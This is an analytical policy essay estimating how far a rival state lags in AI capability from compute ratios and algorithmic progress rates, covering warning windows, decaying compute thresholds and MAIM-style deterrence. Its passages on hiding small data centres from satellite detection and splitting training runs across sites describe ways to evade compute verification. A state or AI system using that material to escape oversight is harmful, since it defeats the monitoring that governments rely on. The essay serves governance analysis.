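| Scott Alexander | 10 | 1–2 years | Keep chip controls; safety rules cost little |
| Anthropic | About 11, if the US tightens controls | Several months now; possibly 12–24 months by 2028 | Tighten chip controls and stop distillation |
| Parrack | 9 between countries, 3.5 between labs | A few months in research, several years in compute | Slow AI research and secure the labs |

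In the AI Futures Project's scenario, one pooled Chinese project gets 10% of the world's advanced compute and the leading American project gets 15–20%, so the compute ratio between the two projects is 1.5 to 2. At g = 3 and h = 5, the formula gives a lag of two to three months, or three to four if methods arrive three months late. The scenario's forecast is therefore consistent with the formula, but it depends on China concentrating two-thirds of its national compute in one project. The group also argues that methods leak too easily for either country to keep a large advantage in them.

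In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that model quality depends mainly on compute, since each country soon copies or steals the other's methods. He estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, which implies that the follower's effective compute grows only 3× to 10× a year. If China got no new chips, that rate would match the usual range for algorithmic progress. If its compute grew 2.9× a year, methods would have to improve only 1.1× to 3.4× a year. The observed lag of seven months suggests that effective compute grows faster than his estimate implies.

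Alexander's argument about policy holds up even if this conversion is wrong. He estimates that safety rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce the compute ratio R from 10 to about 9.8. Because the lag is proportional to ln R, it would shrink by less than 1% whatever g and h are, or by three to six days for a lag of one to two years. Chip exports could matter far more. He cites an IFP projection that selling China more advanced chips could cut America's advantage in newly added compute to about two to one. If the ratio of compute stocks eventually fell that far, the lag would shrink by 70%.

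Anthropic estimates that the United States could lead China by 12–24 months in 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models. With a compute ratio of 11 and methods that improve threefold a year on both sides, a 12-month lead would require China's compute to grow by no more than 3.7× a year, and a 24-month lead by no more than 1.1×. If methods improved tenfold a year (g = 10), even a 12-month lead would require growth of just 1.1×. A 24-month lead would therefore require an almost complete halt to China's chip supply, a much larger compute ratio by 2028, or an end to China's access to American methods. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends, which is a reason to check its forecast against independent ones.

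Parrack's estimate of a few months' lead in research fits both the compute ratio between labs and the observed lags. He bases his case for slowing down on the larger compute ratio between the countries, which he thinks matters more because compute also determines how many AI systems a country can run. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China, an advantage that a lag in months does not capture.

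## How much warning a chip count gives

A government that estimates a rival's lag usually wants to know how long it has to respond. Suppose the rival has a tenth of the compute needed for a dangerous capability and gets no new chips, and the government needs six months to respond. The government then has 19 months to spare at g = 3 but only about one month at g = 50. Both figures assume that methods improve steadily. If the same average improvement comes in sudden tenfold jumps, there is a one in five chance at g = 3 that the rival reaches the capability before the government finishes responding.

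### From a lag to a warning window

The warning window is the time between an observer's first usable sign that a rival is nearing a capability and the rival's reaching it. A chip count becomes usable only when the observer has detected the chips, worked out what they mean and decided what to do. If those three steps together make up the response time, then

warning window = lag − response time

In this calculation, R is the rival's shortfall, the compute the capability takes today divided by the compute the rival has. For a capability the leader has just reached, the shortfall equals the compute ratio. The table uses a tenfold shortfall and an illustrative response time of six months.

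| Algorithmic rate (g) | Lag with no new chips | Warning window | Lag if the rival's compute grows 5× a year | Warning window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 40 months | 34 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3× | 25 months | 19 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 6 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| 50× | 7 months | 1 month | 5 months | None |

The window is much more sensitive to g than the lag is, because the response takes six months whatever g is. Without new chips, the lag at g = 3 is less than four times the lag at g = 50, but the window is 18 times as long.

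With a response time of T months, the window disappears when

g × h = R^(12/T)

If the compute shortfall is tenfold and the response takes six months, the limit is 100× a year. A rival with no new chips would need methods that improve 100× a year to beat the response, but a rival whose compute grows 5× a year would need only 20×. If the shortfall is 3.5×, which is Parrack's ratio between leading labs, the limit is about 12× a year. If methods improve 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, even a rival with no new chips would leave a window of only two weeks.

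The age of the data also reduces the warning time. If a chip count is three months old when an analyst receives it, the rival has already had three months of improvements in methods, so the analyst has three months less warning than the formula gives.

### Why a fixed compute threshold decays

Some laws and proposed treaties set a compute threshold for training runs, above which a developer must report the run, get a licence or stop. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives as examples 10²⁶ FLOP in an executive order by US President Biden and 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. If a threshold is meant to catch every model with a certain capability, it must fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability.

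Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give an example at g = 3. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. (The exact figure is 10,000 / 3², or 1,111.) An inspector who still checked only sites with 10,000 chips would miss it. In general, a threshold that starts at C₀ has to be

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

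after t years. That means lowering it by about 9% a month at g = 3, 17% at g = 10 and 28% at g = 50.

If the regulator lowers the threshold at an estimated rate ĝ while the true rate is g, then after t years the threshold is too high by a factor of (g / ĝ)ᵗ. If the estimate is 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, the threshold is 3.3 times too high after one year and 11 times too high after two. If the estimate is 10× and the true rate is 3×, it is 11 times too low after two years and catches a lot of harmless work. Starting with a threshold ten times lower than necessary provides a temporary safety margin, but it runs out in 23 months if the regulator lowers the threshold threefold a year when it should fall tenfold.

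*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly and set them using tests of what models can do. This would correct an error in ĝ, but only after somebody had trained a model that exposed it. Even with a perfect estimate, a regulator who revised the threshold once a year would have to set it g times too low each January to keep it low enough until December. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Hooker, who thinks hard-coded thresholds are likely to fail for this kind of reason.

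*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes domestic rules with a threshold that rises as the largest runs grow, because the rules should cover only a few frontier models. If those runs grow fivefold a year and g = 3, a threshold that follows the frontier will be 25 times higher in two years, while one that follows a fixed capability will be nine times lower. If the two start at the same number, they will then differ by a factor of 225. Scher and Thiergart point out that a rising threshold may be enough if a government worries only about the most capable models of the day. It does not work for a capability that stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

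The threshold eventually falls to the size of sites that nobody can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. The table combines its findings with the formula, using the example of a capability that today takes 100,000 H100-equivalents running for a few months.

| Chips the run would need | What outsiders could notice | Time until then at g = 3 | At g = 10 | At g = 50 |
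|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant and a steady 10-megawatt load; mostly detectable by satellite | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 50 months | 24 months | 14 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 75 months | 36 months | 21 months |

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes mostly from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Sites using China's own chips would also be easier to spot, since Huawei's site at Horinger uses about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as Koopmanschap and Barten assume. At that rate, 10 megawatts would correspond to about 5,000 H100-equivalents. But a state that deliberately hid a site might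 be able to conceal a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A rival could also split a run across many sites. For example, Scher and Thiergart say that 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each could together do a run that needs 100,000. They think a state that wanted to break an agreement would be quite willing to pay 30% more to train this way, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. That would keep the count accurate, but the number of chips that matters would still fall every year. Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

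### When progress comes in jumps

So far the compute requirement has fallen smoothly, so an observer can predict when the rival's chips will suffice. Suppose instead that methods stay the same for long periods and then suddenly improve tenfold, at random times. If these jumps happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the Poisson model gives the chance of no jump in t years as e^(−λt).

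To average threefold progress a year, the jumps have to add ln 3 a year to the logarithm of efficiency. Each one adds ln 10, so

λ = ln 3 / ln 10 = 0.477 a year

or about one jump every 25 months. One jump closes a tenfold gap, even if the rival gets no new chips. The chance that this happens within six months is

1 − e^(−0.477 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.788 = 21%

and the chance that the gap survives for four years is

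e^(−0.477 × 4) = e^(−1.91) = 15%

The average wait is still 25 months, the same as the fixed-hardware lag at g = 3. But half the time the gap closes within 17 months, and in one case out of five a government that needs six months gets no warning window.

Under the jump model, waiting also doesn't help an observer predict when the jump will come. If nothing has happened after a year, the expected wait is still 25 months and the chance of a jump in the next six months is still 21%. Under smooth progress, a government that has watched a tenfold gap for a year knows that 13 months are left.

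The size of the jumps matters a lot. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI quotes a rough estimate from Dario Amodei of Anthropic that frontier companies often find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and very occasionally 10×. The table keeps the average at threefold a year and changes only the size of the jumps.

| Size of each jump | Jumps a year | Jumps needed to close a tenfold gap | Chance it closes within six months | Chance it lasts four years |
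|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.48 | 1 | 21% | 15% |
| 3.2× | 0.95 | 2 | 8% | 11% |
| 1.2× | 6 | 13 | Under 0.01% | 0.5% |

Real progress is probably a mixture of steady growth and sudden jumps. If half of it (on a log scale) is steady and half comes in tenfold jumps, the gap has an 11% chance of closing within six months, and steady growth alone would close it in 50 months.

There is some evidence that large jumps account for much of the total gain. Epoch AI notes that in the experiments comparing LSTMs with Transformers, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data produced most of the estimated 20,000-fold gain. However, both changes saved more compute as training runs got larger, so developers received the gains gradually over several years.

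Jumps also make g harder to measure. If jumps occur at a rate of 0.48 a year, an analyst who studies three years of data has a 24% chance of seeing none, and would then conclude that methods were hardly improving.

A large shortfall protects against jumps better than the smooth formula suggests. A rival 20 times short instead of ten would need two tenfold jumps, and would have only a 2% chance of getting both within six months. The chance falls this sharply partly because every jump in the model is exactly tenfold. A chip count is quite good at ruling out actors that are far behind. An actor with a thousandth of the compute would need three jumps, and even with smooth progress at g = 50 it would take 21 months.

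### Reasoning models as a real jump

Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a jump. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier GPT models. From this curve, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100 times.

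Developers probably used less than 20% more training compute to get these gains. At g = 3, a tenfold saving equals 25 months of ordinary progress.

The estimate is rough, and it doesn't apply to every skill. About a tenth of the tests Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where someone had taken a photograph. It helped most in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training. About half the gain for the Claude models came from letting the model think longer, which made it write 10 to 20 times as much text. A rival short of chips could therefore train such a model sooner but would have trouble running many copies of it.

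Reasoning models are a worrying precedent for a state that counts chips. A developer can apply the method behind them to a model it already has, without new data centres or another training run of the largest size. The method also spread fast, with 130 days between OpenAI's release of o1-preview and DeepSeek's release of R1. A government that takes six months to respond would still have been deciding what to do when R1 came out, even if it had started work the day o1-preview was released.

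Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at DeepSeek's R1, although they had been able to follow the company's earlier models, which it published. An observer would have even less information about a secret project.

### What the observer cannot see

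A rival's private methods have the same effect as extra chips. If its methods are three times as efficient as the ones the observer knows about, a tenfold shortfall shrinks to 3.3-fold. At g = 3 and with no new chips, that cuts the warning window from 19 months to seven. If its methods were ten times as efficient, the rival could already train the model.

Observers can get some evidence about methods by reading papers, testing released models and following where researchers work. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign AI development and develop ways to monitor compute without the other country's help. Compute is easier to quantify, but when a rival is close behind, one good source inside a laboratory might be more useful than a better chip count.

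The other unknown is how much compute the dangerous capability takes. An analyst can use the leader's training run as a guide if the leader already has the capability, but there is no such guide if no model has reached it. If the best guess could be ten times too high or too low, then at g = 3 a 25-month lag could be anywhere from zero to 50 months.

Barnett argues that nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do or when an AI system will become capable enough to start dangerous developments on its own, so governments may learn where a threshold was only after crossing it. A foreign government has to predict a model's abilities from outside, and even the developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

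This problem is worst for a state that is watching the leader. The United States can compare a count of Chinese chips with what American models took to train. China knows that the United States has the most chips, but it has no earlier model to compare them with. A chip count would therefore give China very little warning of a new American capability.

### Threatening to stop a rival's project

The warning window matters most to a state that is prepared to use force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, they sabotage its project before it succeeds. The sabotage would start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres. Every state knows this, so each has a reason not to try.

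The threat works only if a state notices a dangerous project in time. Suppose the state assumes g = 3 and plans to spend 19 months on diplomacy before acting against a rival that has a tenth of the compute it needs. If g is really 50, the rival succeeds in month seven, a year before the planned action. If the state assumes 50 and g is really 3, it decides after one month that it has to attack, 18 months earlier than necessary, and may start a war over a project that talks could have stopped.

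Arnold describes the same two errors without giving numbers. A state might mistake a rival's stockpiling of chips for an ordinary cloud service for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a new design that makes the rival's existing chips sufficient. He also worries about a spiral in which each side wants to attack first because it expects the other to attack. He proposes tracking algorithms, model designs and data as closely as chips.

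MIRI thinks the main weakness is the red line, the step that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at the point where thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react, and that companies will approach it gradually, with no single step that obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, so MIRI considers the argument circular.

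*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections have automated research taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals enough time. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They don't think deterrence needs a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

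The point about races is right, but it doesn't give governments more time to respond. If automated research took four months, a government that needed six to respond would still be too late, so the argument depends on states deciding much faster than that. The comparison with the power grid is also incomplete, because a state knows when its grid has failed, even if it hasn't said exactly how it would respond, but it may not know whether the AI development it wants to deter has happened.

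MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which gives more warning. At g = 3, holding a rival to a hundredth rather than a tenth of the compute a capability requires adds 25 months. But like any other compute threshold, a limit on chips gives less warning over time. To keep the same warning, states would have to cut the limit to a third of its level each year, and each cut would forbid more ordinary uses of AI.

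### Whether to plan for the shortest lag

Some analysts want governments to plan as if the shortest plausible lag were the true one. Barnett argues for acting early because many changes that would end a government's control are hard or impossible to reverse, while tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them cost relatively little today. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches a similar view with an economic model of two competing blocs. In thousands of simulations, the follower gained much more from acting while the gap was small than from acting later. Sytsma concludes that the time to act may be shorter than an ordinary policy cycle and recommends preparing options in advance. The model covers economic dominance, not a race to one dangerous capability, and it assumes that AI can fully replace human labour.

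Also, in the jump model, a government that prepares for the average lag of 25 months will be too late more than half the time, even if g = 3 is the right average.

There are also good reasons not to plan this way. The evidence for the fastest rates is weak, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting a rival's compute may also slow its algorithmic progress.

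A government that always assumed the worst would also be in a constant state of alarm from the first day. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and keeps buying chips, a rate of 50× gives a lag of five months, which is already less than the six-month response time. Leaders couldn't use a constant alarm to decide when to act. If the rival knew that its opponent planned like this, it would have more reason to hide its work or strike first.

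How early to act depends on what the action costs. Suppose that every month of being late costs c_L and every month of being early costs c_E. The expected cost is lowest if the government is ready by the date when the chance that the rival has already succeeded is

c_E / (c_E + c_L)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, this chance is 10%. With no new chips, a tenfold shortfall and Ho's interval for g, that date is seven months away, so a government that needs six months has to start within a month. If both errors are equally bad, the date is the median, 12 months away. If being early is nine times as bad as being late, the date is 40 months away, and the rival will probably have succeeded by then.

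Preparations such as tracking chips, improving intelligence and agreeing in advance who decides are like the first case, because a government loses little by making them too soon. An attack on another country's data centres is closer to the last case, at least when a chip count is the only evidence. A government would need evidence from inside the project to justify attacking earlier. In this calculation, losses grow steadily with time. This is a simplification, because being one day late could be as bad as being a year late if the rival gained a permanent advantage.

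Other measures work however long the lag is. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States become more resilient so that it depends less on being first. Mazarr similarly prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A country with well-defended computer networks, for instance, would lose less if a rival's hacking system arrived a year earlier than expected.
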